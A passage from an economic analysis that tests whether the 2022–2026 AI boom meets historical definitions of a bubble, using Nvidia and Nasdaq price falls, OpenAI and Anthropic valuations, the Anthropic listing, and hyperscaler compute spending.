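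Several of these features also predicted low returns, and Greenwood and colleagues argue that this meets Fama's standard. The American evidence is limited. After correction for multiple tests, four features predicted returns relative to Treasury bills, but none predicted returns relative to the market. Greenwood and colleagues also found it virtually impossible to profit within one year, because even correct calls came too early. Over two years or more, an investor could have profited if they had already known which features would matter.

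### National stock markets that doubled

Goetzmann reached a much more reassuring conclusion from whole stock markets. His data cover 41 countries, some going back to 1900, and include 72 cases of a market doubling within a calendar year and 460 of a market doubling over three years.

| Outcome | After doubling in one year | After doubling in three years | Any market |
|---|---|---|---|
| At half its value or less one year later | 4.2% | 4.6% | About 2% |
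| At half its value or less five years later | 15.3% | 10.4% | 6.3% |
| At double its value or more five years later | 26.4% | 21.7% | About 26% |

A boom roughly doubled the chance of a crash in the following year, but the chance stayed small. Five years after a boom, markets were more likely to have doubled again than to have halved.

Most of the gap between 53% and 4% comes from the definition of a crash. Greenwood and colleagues measure the fall from the highest price after the run-up, while Goetzmann compares the price at the end of the boom with the price one or five years later. Computer hardware shares stood at 68 two years after a starting level of 100, and had crashed by the first measure but not by the second. By Goetzmann's measure, only two of the 40 American industries (5%) had lost half their value after one year, almost the same as his figure for national markets. After two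 years, eight had (20%).

The samples also differ in other ways. A whole market is more diversified than an industry, which should make crashes rarer. Goetzmann also includes recoveries from slumps, which have little in common with the AI boom. Britain's market, for example, is in his list because it doubled in 1975 after a severe slump, and over the next five years it tripled.

Which figure to use depends on the purpose. A pension fund that will hold its shares for years can use Goetzmann's figure, but a bank whose customers borrow against shares needs to know about falls from the peak, because some customers will have borrowed when prices were highest.

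### How much evidence there is

The 40 run-ups represent fewer than 40 independent cases, because several industries often rose together. Four of the 21 American crashes came from the dot-com boom, and another four from the late 1920s. If run-ups less than two years apart count as one boom, the 40 run-ups become 14 booms, and the 21 crashes fall into eight periods.

Treating all 40 run-ups as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 68% for the chance of a crash. With only 14 independent cases and the same proportion of crashes, the interval widens to about 26% to 79%. Even the lower end is well above the normal 14%, so the warning has some value, but 53% is only a rough estimate. Greenwood and colleagues adjust their standard errors for run-ups in the same year and say the evidence needs "a grain of salt".

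The 107 foreign cases provide less evidence than 107 independent cases would, because the same booms occurred in several countries. The dot-com boom, for example, produced run-ups in ten of the countries. The foreign cases also show how much the timing can vary. In Germany, the rule identified the boom 23 months before the peak, and shares more than doubled in between, while in Switzerland it identified the boom only at the peak.

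According to WNIN's *What's a bubble* (2013), Fama would be convinced if Shiller correctly predicted the next ten bubbles, and Shiller replied that he probably could if he lived long enough. The United States had eight crash periods in 84 years, and at that rate ten would take about a century.

Studies that cover only the stock markets open today will also underestimate how often investors lost everything, because they leave out markets that wars and revolutions closed. Goetzmann includes several of these markets and records a near-total loss for each. When he treated every gap in the data as a total loss, crashes became more frequent both after booms and in general, but his main result held. Greenwood and colleagues' foreign data are a poorer guide to markets that fail, because they come mostly from 1996 onwards and cover only countries with more than eight years of records.

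### Applying the frequencies to an AI share index

Suppose an index of AI shares has risen by 130% in two years while the whole market has risen by 25%. It has beaten the market by 105 percentage points, so it belongs with the 40 American industries that at least doubled. Judging by their record, it has about an even chance of falling 40% or more from some peak within the next two years. After such a fall, a bank that had lent 70 dollars against every 100 dollars of AI shares at the peak would hold collateral worth 60 dollars or less, which is a good reason to lend less.

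The record of steep rises doesn't show when a crash would happen, and it gives investors no reason to expect AI shares to do worse than other shares. It also doesn't establish that AI shares are overpriced. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that investors may reasonably value a new industry more highly as good news arrives, until something disappoints them.

AI companies may also have grown too large for the rule to work as intended. If their shares make up 10% of the market and rise by 150% while other shares rise by 20%, the whole market rises by 33%, and AI shares beat it by 117 percentage points. If AI shares make up 40% of the market, the same rises lift the market by 72%, so AI shares beat it by only 78 points and do not qualify, although the boom is just as steep and a crash would do more damage.

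The size of a run-up also depends on which companies are counted. Greenwood and colleagues used an industry classification that did not depend on which shares had risen. An AI index drawn up today would include Broadcom, whose shares rose from about 47 dollars in November 2022 to 325 in October 2025, according to Sarkar and Wells. Choosing companies because they have become important to AI partly means choosing shares that have already risen sharply, so the index would show a steep run-up even if the typical company in the business had done much worse.

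The choice of start date can create a run-up in the same way. An index that falls from 160 to 100 and then climbs to 210 has gained 110% from its low but only 31% from its old peak. If it stood at 150 five years earlier, its five-year gain is 40%, and Greenwood and colleagues would exclude it as a recovery. Measurements of the AI boom that start from the low of late 2022 need the same five-year check.

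The end date needs equal care, because the AI boom has already lasted more than two years. An index that first qualified in early 2024 and had not fallen by 40% by early 2026 counts as a run-up without a crash, even if it halves in 2027. It can qualify again, but only on its gains over the latest two years, not on all its gains since 2022. Without a deadline, almost any warning of a crash eventually comes true. Shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese bank, doubled in 1602. Goetzmann notes that investors who sold the next year would have missed a 20-year boom and waited 80 years to be proved right.

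## What the share prices and valuations of AI companies show

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, so a path-based definition can now be applied to both their rise and their fall. The result depends mainly on how large a fall the rule requires. By 20 November, Nvidia's share price had fallen more than 47% from its peak, which is enough for rules that require 35% or 40% but just short of the 50% that Lind suggested. The Nasdaq Composite index had fallen less than 20%, which is not a crash under any of the rules for shares. OpenAI is not listed, so it has no daily share price that could fall.

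| Series | Rise before the peak | Peak | Largest fall | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 420% in three years | 6 October 2026, about 240 dollars | Over 47%, by 20 November | About 34% below the peak on 1 December, then a 7.8% drop on 4 December |
| Nasdaq Composite | About 100% in three years | Autumn 2026, between 26,500 and 27,900 | 15–19%, by 20 November | 9–13% below the peak |
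| China's STAR 50 | Not established | Mid-2026 | About 40%, by late October | Not established |
| OpenAI (funding deals) | About fourfold per share, October 2024 to March 2026 | None yet | None recorded | No market price |
| Anthropic (funding rounds, then listed shares) | About 18-fold per share, March 2025 to November 2026 | Record close on 4 December 2026 | 24% from the first day's close, in late November | At its record |

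The next table compares these paths with the main cut-offs. Lind's rule requires a rise of 50% in three years, or 100% in five, followed by a fall of 50%.

| Series | Up 50% in three years | Up 100% in three years | Down 35% | Down 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, by less than three points |
| Nasdaq Composite | Yes | Borderline | No | No |
| STAR 50 | Not established | Not established | Yes | Not by late October |
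| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No price to test | No price to test |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Only from the first day's high | No |

### Nvidia and the Nasdaq

Nvidia's shares closed at 125.53 dollars on 20 November, according to 财联社's *美股收盘* (2026), a Chinese market report. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026) put that close more than 47% below the peak, which implies a peak of about 240 dollars. The shares had cost about 46 dollars three years earlier, so the rise exceeds every fixed three-year cut-off. A further drop of about 5% would have brought the fall to Lind's threshold, and the shares dropped 14% on 20 November alone.

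Nvidia's shares then recovered by about a quarter. By 1 December they were roughly 34% below their record, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover more* (2026). Quinn and Turner allow three years for a price to halve, so Nvidia could still qualify as a bubble until October 2029. A single close below about 120 dollars would be enough, even if the price recovered the next day.

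A rule scaled by volatility gives a different result. At a volatility of 40 points, Bordo and Jeanne's formula requires a rise of 419%. Nvidia's rise was almost exactly that before adjusting for inflation and slightly less after. Its fall was far smaller than the required 77%. By the standards of a very volatile share, autumn 2026 was bad but not extraordinary.

The Nasdaq Composite closed at 22,617.73 on 20 November. It had first fallen 10% below its peak earlier that week, which implies a peak between about 26,500 and 27,900 and a fall of 15–19%. The index stood at about 13,400 in early October 2023, so it had roughly doubled in three years by its peak. With inflation of 3% a year, the real rise was between 81% and 91%, which is less than a doubling but close to the 85% that Bordo and Jeanne's formula requires for a share index. It is therefore arguable whether the rise was large enough,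 but the fall was too small under any of the rules.

### The STAR 50

The STAR 50 follows fifty large companies on Shanghai's technology board, including the chip makers SMIC and Cambricon. By late October 2026 it had reportedly fallen about 40% from its mid-2026 peak. It is the clearest test among the share indexes because its fall was twice as large as the Nasdaq's and took only a few months. A scandal at one company could not easily cause such a large fall in an index of fifty.

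The 40% figure covers only the fall, and only up to October. Whether the episode counts as a bubble also depends on the rise, though a bigger rise does not always make it more likely to count as one. The table starts the index at 100 and applies a 40% fall after rises of three different sizes over three years.

| Rise | Level at the peak | Level after the fall | Fall of at least 35% | Fall of at least 50% | Whole gain lost |
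|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 90 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 100% | 200 | 120 | Yes | No | No |
| 150% | 250 | 150 | Yes | No | No |

All three cases would satisfy Oust and Hrafnkelsson's rule for a large housing bubble. Only the first, which had the smallest boom, would satisfy Goetzmann and colleagues' rule for the American market. None would meet Lind's criteria or Quinn and Turner's unless the index lost another sixth of its late-October value.

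A 35% cut-off meant for house prices also suits the STAR 50 poorly, because the index had already lost more than half its value between its 2020 peak and early 2024. If the index did double before its peak and has not fallen much further since October, the fairest description is a severe crash in Chinese technology shares that meets a lenient version of Lind's definition but not the original.

### The falls of November 2026 and their causes

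The week that ended on 20 November was the Nasdaq 100's worst since March 2020, according to IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026). This index contains the hundred largest non-financial companies on the exchange, so technology weighs more heavily in it than in the Composite. 财联社 gives these figures for the week:

| Index | Change on 20 November | Change over the week | Position relative to the peak |
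|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | -1.93% | -8.02% | At least 10% below |
| S&P 500 | -3.70% | -8.61% | At least 10% below |
| Nasdaq Composite | -5.28% | -10.02% | At least 10% below |
| Nasdaq 100 | -5.61% | -10.43% | 20% below |

Investors and analysts gave at least three kinds of reason, including financing and interest rates. Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at Treasury Partners, told reporters that the market was repricing AI as companies built data centres more slowly, money became scarcer and technology earnings grew slowly. The president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve said that day that she would consider raising interest rates at several meetings in a row.

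Nvidia also had troubles of its own. MarketWatch lists chief executive Jensen Huang's resignation, a board investigation into his conduct, and a Reuters report that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining the company's accounts. Three days before the 14% drop, Nvidia had reported very strong earnings and raised its revenue forecast for the following year. But the shares had been under pressure before the resignation because investors doubted that demand for AI would last.

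Comparing Nvidia with the Nasdaq 100 gives a rough estimate of how much these troubles mattered. The index had lost 20%, so a share that matched it would have fallen from 240 dollars to 192. Nvidia fell to about 126, a third below that. The gap probably understates the part of the fall specific to Nvidia, because the company is one of the largest in the index and helped pull it down. But some of the extra fall may reflect doubts about AI, since a chip maker is more exposed to them than most companies in the index.

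A path-based rule ignores the distinction and counts the whole fall. If one more damaging headline had taken another 5% off the shares, Nvidia would have met Lind's definition, even though nobody would have learned anything new about demand for chips. News about the company also helped drive the recovery. Huang's unexpected return as chief executive was one of the main causes, according to Associated Press. To judge whether investors had overestimated AI, one would have to separate the company's troubles from the industry's.

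The recovery did not show that the fall was over either. On 1 December the Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,800.05, and a technology analyst quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) took the market's resilience to bad headlines as a sign that selling pressure was fading. Three days later the index fell 2.37% to 24,186.78. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) attributes the drop to news that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about 50 billion dollars for two months, nearly 20% below its internal target, and that Nvidia was expected to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report.

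A 10% fall in share prices does not reliably predict a larger one. Chris Larkin of the broker E*Trade, quoted by 财联社, said that only 5 of the 15 American market corrections (falls of 10%) since 1983 became bear markets (falls of 20%).

### Why a funding round is not a market price

A bubble is harder to identify in the valuations of AI developers than in house prices. Thousands of homes are sold in a country every quarter, and statisticians can combine the sales into an index. A private company sells new shares perhaps once or twice a year, to a few investors who negotiate the terms. Oust and Hrafnkelsson's method requires thirteen quarters of prices to identify a single peak, and most AI developers do not have that many comparable prices.

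Companies also choose when to sell shares. A developer with good news can raise money quickly at a higher valuation, while one with bad news can cut costs, borrow or wait, leaving its last reported valuation unchanged. The record of valuations therefore includes many of the rises but few of the falls, and a developer may go bankrupt without ever having raised money at a lower valuation.

Even on the day of a deal, the post-money valuation can be well above the company's value, because it is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, as if all shares were worth the same. New investors in private companies usually receive preferred shares, which often entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

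Suppose investors pay 100 billion dollars for a tenth of a company, which gives it a post-money valuation of 1,000 billion. The company has an even chance of ending up worth 1,400 billion or 60 billion. The investors' tenth is worth 140 billion in the good case, and in the bad case they are paid before other shareholders and take all 60 billion. Their shares are worth 100 billion on average, so they have paid a fair price. But the whole company is worth only 730 billion on average, so the post-money valuation overstates its value by 37%.

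The headline valuation can also stay flat while the company's value falls. Suppose its prospects worsen, so that it will be worth either 1,000 billion or 100 billion. A new investor who pays 100 billion for a tenth of the company, and is again first in line to be repaid, gets 100 billion back in both cases and will still accept the deal. The post-money valuation remains 1,000 billion, although the company's average value has fallen by about a quarter, from 730 billion to 550 billion.

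In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev compared private companies' reported valuations with their own estimates of fair value. They used legal filings to find the share terms of 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, then valued each class of share according to its terms. The reported valuations were on average 48% above the estimates, and 14 companies were overstated by more than 100%. Almost half of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion by these estimates.

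Those companies belong to an earlier generation than today's AI developers, so the 48% can't simply be applied to OpenAI. The right to be repaid first is worth most when a company may well sell for less than investors put in. An AI developer that has raised $150 billion and is worth $900 billion could lose four-fifths of its value before repayment became a serious concern. Other protections, such as a guaranteed return when the company lists its shares, can matter at much higher values.

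### OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations

Both companies' valuations rose at every deal in the table below, but new money makes the rises look larger than they were. In May 2026 Anthropic raised 65 billion dollars at a post-money valuation of 965 billion, so investors valued the existing company at 900 billion. From the previous valuation of 380 billion, the headline valuation rose 154%, while the existing shares gained about 137%. The last column makes this adjustment throughout. The adjusted figures still somewhat overstate the rise in the share price, because the companies also issue shares to staff and lenders.

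| Company | Deal | New money (bn dollars) | Post-money valuation (bn dollars) | Rise per share since the previous deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2024 | 6.6 | 157 | – |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | 40 | 300 | 66% |
| OpenAI | October 2025, sale of staff shares | 0 | 500 | 67% |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | 122 | 852 | 46% |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | 3.5 | 61.5 | – |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | 13 | 183 | 176% |
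| Anthropic | February 2026 | 30 | 380 | 91% |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | 65 | 965 | 137% |
| Anthropic | November 2026, stock market listing | 118 | About 1,500 | About 43% |

OpenAI's shares roughly quadrupled between October 2024 and March 2026, and Anthropic's rose about 18-fold between March 2025 and its listing. Both rises are several times larger than every fixed cut-off for a bubble. However, the deals that set these prices are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's $300 billion valuation in March 2025 came from a deal that let the Japanese investor SoftBank reduce its commitment if OpenAI did not reorganise itself by the end of the year. Its $500 billion valuation in October 2025 came from a sale of existing shares, which brought OpenAI no money.

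On 4 December, SoftBank's shares went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% within one day's trading in Tokyo when the Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's revenue shortfall, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Investors evidently thought OpenAI was worth less than they had believed that morning, but the record of OpenAI's valuations does not show this, because its valuation changes only when somebody agrees a new price. SoftBank's shares are a crude substitute, since the company owns much else and has debts of its own, but they are priced every day.

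Oracle, whose shares fell to their lowest in more than three years on the same news, is another imperfect proxy. A researcher could use an index of such companies to estimate a fall in OpenAI's value, but the estimate would rely on a model of how closely their fortunes depend on OpenAI's. A path-based definition is attractive mainly because anyone can check it against published prices, and relying on a model gives up that advantage.

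OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Until then, analysts using the path-based definition can identify a boom in OpenAI's valuation but can hardly detect a crash.

### Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market

Anthropic's valuation became much easier to follow on 19 November, when its shares began trading. The company and some existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares at 83 dollars each, raising 93.5 billion dollars (Anthropic, 2026). This includes 147 million extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Seven suppliers and partners, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another 26 billion dollars' worth at the same price.

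| Date | Price (dollars) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | 83 | Anthropic |
| 19 November, first trade | 111.50 | CBS News |
| 19 November, high | 114.99 | CBS News |
| 19 November, close | Just over 97 | Stan |
| Following week, low | 73.85 | AiSeek |
| 30 November, close | 106.45 | AiSeek |
| 4 December, during trading | 124.08 | 第一财经 |

The low comes from an automated news summary, AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), so it deserves some caution. If it is right, the shares fell 36% in about a week from their first-day high of $114.99, more than the 35% that Oust and Hrafnkelsson require. Measured from the first day's close, they fell only 24%, which does not meet that threshold. The close is the better starting point because very few people can have bought at the high.

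The shares recovered from the fall, reaching 124.08 dollars on 4 December during their seventh straight day of gains, according to 第一财经's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026). They closed that day more than 4% higher, at a record, BÖRSE ONLINE reported.

News reports of Anthropic's total value are a much worse guide than its share price. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, puts the value at 1.3 trillion dollars, while others reported 1.75 trillion for the same close. The gap comes from the number of shares counted. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), the offer price valued the company at about 1.5 trillion dollars on a "fully diluted" basis. This basis includes shares that the company may have to issue later, for example to staff with options. At 83 dollars a share, that valuation implies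 about 18 billion shares, while 1.3 trillion at the closing price of 97 dollars implies about 13.4 billion.

On the second day, MarketWatch put the company's market value at 1.18 trillion dollars, roughly a tenth below the matching figure of 1.3 trillion. Anyone who compiles a series from headlines could instead compare it with the 1.75 trillion reported the day before and wrongly conclude that the company had lost 33% of its value in a single day.

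The listing also provides newer evidence about private valuations. May's valuation of 965 billion dollars comes to about 58 dollars for each share that existed before the sale. Even at their lowest, the listed shares cost about 27% more, so in this case the last private valuation did not overstate what public investors would pay six months later. But Anthropic's business had grown enormously. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports revenue of 33.2 billion dollars in the first nine months of 2026, up from 2.5 billion a year earlier, so a valuation that was too high in May could have become reasonable by November. Companies also tend to list when they expect a good price, which makes a successful listing weak evidence about developers that have stayed private.

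### How the choice of series changes the verdict

On 4 December Nvidia fell by almost 8% and Anthropic set a record. Both are leading AI companies, but someone who followed only Nvidia would have had the opposite impression from someone who followed only Anthropic. Broadcom and AMD, two other chip companies, fell about as much as Nvidia, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 12%. Apple and Meta each lost 0.3%. The news was bad for companies that sell or rent out chips, but apparently not for Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival.

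An index's movements depend on which companies it includes and how it weights them. The S&P 500 fell about 1.5% on 4 December even though more of its shares rose than fell, because the index gives most weight to the largest companies and those fell hardest. An index that weighted every company equally would have moved much less. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December, so the index will include its future gains and losses but none of its earlier 18-fold rise.

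The starting date matters even more when measuring the rise. The table shows the Nasdaq Composite's gain from each of four dates to its peak, and how much of that gain it had lost by 20 November.

| Starting point | Level | Rise to the peak | Share of the gain lost by 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous peak, November 2021 | 16,060 | 65–74% | 37–45% |
| Low of late 2022 | 10,200 | 160–173% | 24–30% |
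| Early October 2023 | 13,400 | 98–108% | 30–37% |
| Start of 2026 | 23,240 | 14–20% | All of it |

Measured from its low in late 2022, the Nasdaq had an enormous boom with a modest setback. Measured from its previous peak, it rose about 12% a year over almost five years, which is good but hardly dramatic. An investor who bought at the start of 2026 saw their whole gain disappear. The Nasdaq doesn't qualify as a bubble under the rules for shares from any of these starting points, but they give very different impressions of how close it came.

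Whether Nvidia's shares met Lind's 50% threshold for a bubble could have depended on the currency used. Their 47% fall left an investor with 53 cents of every dollar. If the dollar had lost 6% against another currency over the same weeks, an investor who counted in that currency would have kept just under half, and the shares would have met the threshold in that currency but not in dollars. The natural remedy is to use the currency in which the shares trade and adjust for inflation there, as most of the historical studies do. But researchers who compare the STAR 50 with American shares have to convert one of them or accept that they are measuring the two falls in different units.

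The frequency of the data can matter as much as any of these choices. Many long-run studies use month-end prices. Nvidia's shares fell 47% from their peak in daily closing prices, but they were down less than 36% at the end of October and had recovered to about 36% below the peak by 30 November. A monthly series would therefore show a fall of at most 36%. With a cut-off of 40%, the fall would count as a crash in the daily data but not in the monthly data.

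## Whether a boom and bust can be read from compute spending

Spending may look like a better record of a boom and bust than share prices, because large companies report their capital expenditure every quarter. AI share prices react to scandals and interest rates as well as to AI, and OpenAI has no daily share price.

Lind's definition covers only prices. He explicitly excluded construction cycles, so a surge and slump in house building is not a bubble in his sense unless house prices also surge and slump. The definition used by Charles Kindleberger, the historian of financial crises, gives more support for including spending, because it mentions cash flows as well as prices, and capital expenditure is a cash flow. Wang and Chen group him with the economist Hyman Minsky because both saw bubbles as part of a longer cycle in which a new opportunity attracts credit, followed by speculation and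 then distress. On that view, a collapse in spending is one stage of the cycle, but neither man treated it as enough to identify a bubble.

By extension, compute spending would be in a bubble if it rose dramatically over several months or years and then almost immediately fell dramatically.

### Why spending can halve while capital keeps growing

The main difficulty is that each year's spending buys chips and buildings that last for several years, so a company may have to cut spending a great deal just to slow the growth of its computing capacity.

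Suppose an industry starts with one unit of computing capital, doubles it every year for three years, and then expands it by 10%. A fifth of the capital wears out each year, so companies have to pay for replacements as well as growth.

| Year | Capital at start | Worn out | Capital at end | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 8 | 4.8 |
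| 4 | 8 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 2.4 |

Investment quadruples in two years and then halves, which would meet most of the cut-offs for a boom and bust in share prices. Yet the industry ends with more computing capital than ever, and nobody has made a mistake, since the companies may have planned to build quickly and then settle to 10% growth.

If capital *K* grows at a rate *g* and a fraction *d* of it wears out, investment is (*g* + *d*)*K*. With *d* at 20%, if capital has been doubling every year, investment falls once capital growth slows to less than 40%. The effect is weaker when equipment wears out faster. If half the capital wore out each year, the slowdown in the table would cut investment from 6 to 4.8, a fall of only 20%. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, argues that AI chips may become obsolete within two or three years. If so, a halving of spending would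 be harder to explain as an ordinary slowdown, because with half the capital wearing out each year, a cut from 6 to 3 would shrink the stock by an eighth.

A defender of the extension can reply that Lind's definition doesn't require a mistake either, since share prices can also soar and crash without one. But a fall in spending differs from a fall in price in two ways. Shareholders lose half their money when a share price halves, whereas a company that halves its investment loses nothing by doing so. Everyone can also know years ahead that spending will fall. A share price that everyone expected to halve next year would drop at once, but companies can publish a plan to spend less in 2028 and keep spending until then.

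A fall in compute spending does hurt suppliers. A chip maker that sold 4.8 units in the third year sells 2.4 in the fourth, and may have built factories to make more. The fall is therefore better evidence about Nvidia's future earnings than about whether the hyperscalers wasted their money.

### The spending record

The combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was flat in 2023 and has grown by at least half every year since.

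| Year | Capital expenditure (bn dollars) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 150 | – |
| 2023 | About 150 | About 0% |
| 2024 | About 250 | About 67% |
| 2025 | About 380 | About 52% |
| 2026 (company plans) | 720–740 | About 90% |

The first two figures are rounded sums from the companies' accounts. The third is derived from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which puts the four companies' spending in the third quarter of 2026 at over 210 billion dollars, or 84% of their spending in all of 2024. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* gives the 2025 figure for "the big hyperscalers", which may not be exactly the same companies as in the other rows.

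This series has not fallen. Third-quarter spending was a record, 22% higher than in the second quarter and 84% higher than a year earlier. The companies' spending plans for 2026 rose from at least 640 billion dollars in January to 720–745 billion in July, then fell to 720–740 billion in October. Meta raised the bottom of its range by 5 billion, and Microsoft cut its plan by 5 billion because outside suppliers of data-centre capacity were late.

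The first quarterly fall in spending could come soon without meaning much. The four companies had spent over 515 billion dollars by the end of September, so their plans leave roughly 205–225 billion for the last quarter. The lower figure would be a slight drop from the third quarter, smaller than the differences in accounting. For the second quarter, Fitzgerald's growth rate implies about 172 billion dollars, while the brokerage Changjiang Securities counted 165 billion for the same four companies, as reported in 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026).

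The compute spending of AI developers is much harder to follow, because they mostly rent computing power under private contracts. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, but a single estimate can't show a trend. Anthropic has listed its shares and must now publish regular accounts, so outsiders will be able to track its costs. Even good figures for developers would overlap with those for the hyperscalers. Cloud companies buy chips to rent to developers, so adding the developers' rent to the cloud companies' capital expenditure counts much of the same computing twice.

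The arithmetic of the earlier example suggests that the four hyperscalers could cut their spending by 60%, more than Lind's threshold for a fall, without reducing their capital. If a fifth of that capital wears out each year, and they owned between nothing and 400 billion dollars' worth at the end of 2022, they will own 1.3–1.4 trillion dollars' worth by the end of 2026. Replacing what wears out in 2027 would then cost only about 250–290 billion dollars.

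In a similar comparison, S&P Global's research arm expects S&P 500 companies' capital expenditure to reach 206% of depreciation, the highest since the 1980s, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). If depreciation measured wear accurately, these companies could halve their investment and roughly maintain what they own. A high ratio therefore shows that companies are expanding fast, but also that their spending can fall a long way before their assets shrink.

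### Forecasts and forecast cuts

Most forecasters expect another large rise in capital spending in 2027 and a sharp slowdown in 2028. The table includes forecasts collected in 文's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026), EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) and 中华网's *AI基建烧钱潮踩刹车了吗 资本开支预测下调40%* (2026). The forecasts cover different groups of companies, so their totals are not comparable.

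| Forecaster | Spending covered | 2027 | 2028 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | AI-related | 1.4 trillion dollars | Quarterly spending almost flat by early in the year | 文 |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers | 1.2 trillion dollars, up 50% | – | 文 |
| Entext | Hyperscalers | Up about 25% | – | 文 |
| TrendForce | Nine cloud companies | Over 1.5 trillion dollars, up at least 57% | – | EconoTimes |
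| Bloomberg | Hyperscalers and smaller AI clouds | Up about 40% | Up by a high single-digit percentage | 中华网 |
| Morgan Stanley | Cloud companies | – | Up 12% | 文 |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | – | Down about 10% | 文 |

Computing capital could grow rapidly even under the one forecast of a fall in spending. If the four hyperscalers spend 50% more in 2027 and 10% less in 2028, their capital will still grow by about a quarter in 2028, again assuming that a fifth of it wears out each year.

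In December 2026, forecasts of compute spending moved in opposite directions. S&P Global raised its forecast of total spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle for 2026–2030 to 5.8 trillion dollars, from 5.3 trillion in August. Within days, Bloomberg cut its 2027–2030 forecast for smaller AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave by about 40%, from 1.27 trillion dollars to 755 billion. It also cut its forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%. The analysts attributed the cuts to expensive borrowing and slow power supply, which hurt smaller companies most because they have less cash of their own.

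Bloomberg's 40% cut is large enough to count as a crash under several of the rules for prices, but no company had yet cut its spending by that much. Like a price, a forecast for a fixed period should fall only when there is news, so a researcher could look for a rise and fall in successive forecasts for, say, 2028. The result would depend on whose forecasts the researcher chose, and analysts often revise theirs after share prices have moved.

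### Why the spending figures mislead

Computing tends to get cheaper, so spending growth understates how much more of it companies are buying. If the cost of a unit of computing falls by 30% in a year, a company that cuts its budget from 100 billion dollars to 70 billion still buys as much as before. But some costs have recently risen. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) quotes Nvidia's finance chief describing "extreme pricing conditions in memory" in August 2026, and TrendForce expects more expensive components to raise the average price of an AI server rack. If equipment prices rose by 15% in a year when spending rose by 90%, companies got only 65% more equipment. A later drop in memory prices would reduce spending even if companies built everything they had planned.

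Announced commitments are larger than outlays and easy to confuse with them. Alphabet's October filing lists 1.08 trillion dollars of commitments that run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). That total includes energy and leases, and is more than five times the company's planned capital expenditure this year. Alphabet and the four other large spenders have together committed over 3 trillion dollars. Adding these commitments to capital expenditure counts much of the money twice, once when a company signs the contract and again when it pays. New commitments could also collapse in a year when companies are still working through existing contracts.

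Hyperscalers can also rent data centres instead of building them. Meta's 27-billion-dollar Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs to a joint venture of which the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). If more hyperscalers rented, their own capital expenditure could fall while construction continued at the same rate.

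Power shortages lower spending by delaying purchases that companies still want to make. This is almost the opposite of a bust, in which companies have built more than customers want. Microsoft forecast more than 50 billion dollars of spending for the September quarter but spent 45.2 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Morgan Stanley estimates that American data centres will be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028, about a third of what they need. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that in November analysts were trimming their forecasts while companies that rent out chips had customers lined up for years. A shortage can also leave companies with equipment they have paid for but cannot use. Emails reported by Business Insider in October indicated that Amazon expected to receive about 5 billion dollars' worth of Nvidia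 racks before it could install them, with about 3 billion more each month. Amazon called the practice routine. Sterling notes that nobody has disclosed how many racks are in storage or for how long.

### Circular deals

When AI valuations and compute spending rise together, one does not necessarily confirm the other, because a single circular deal can raise both. In such a deal, a supplier funds a customer who then buys from it.

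Suppose a chip maker invests 10 billion dollars in a cloud company, which spends all of it on the chip maker's chips. The cloud company's capital expenditure and the chip maker's revenue each rise by 10 billion. If the chips cost 3 billion to make, the chip maker reports 7 billion in extra profit before tax, although it has 3 billion less cash and a stake that may turn out to be worthless. If investors expect such sales every year and value the chip maker at 25 times earnings, its market value rises by up to 175 billion dollars. The investment also helps set a price for the cloud company's shares.

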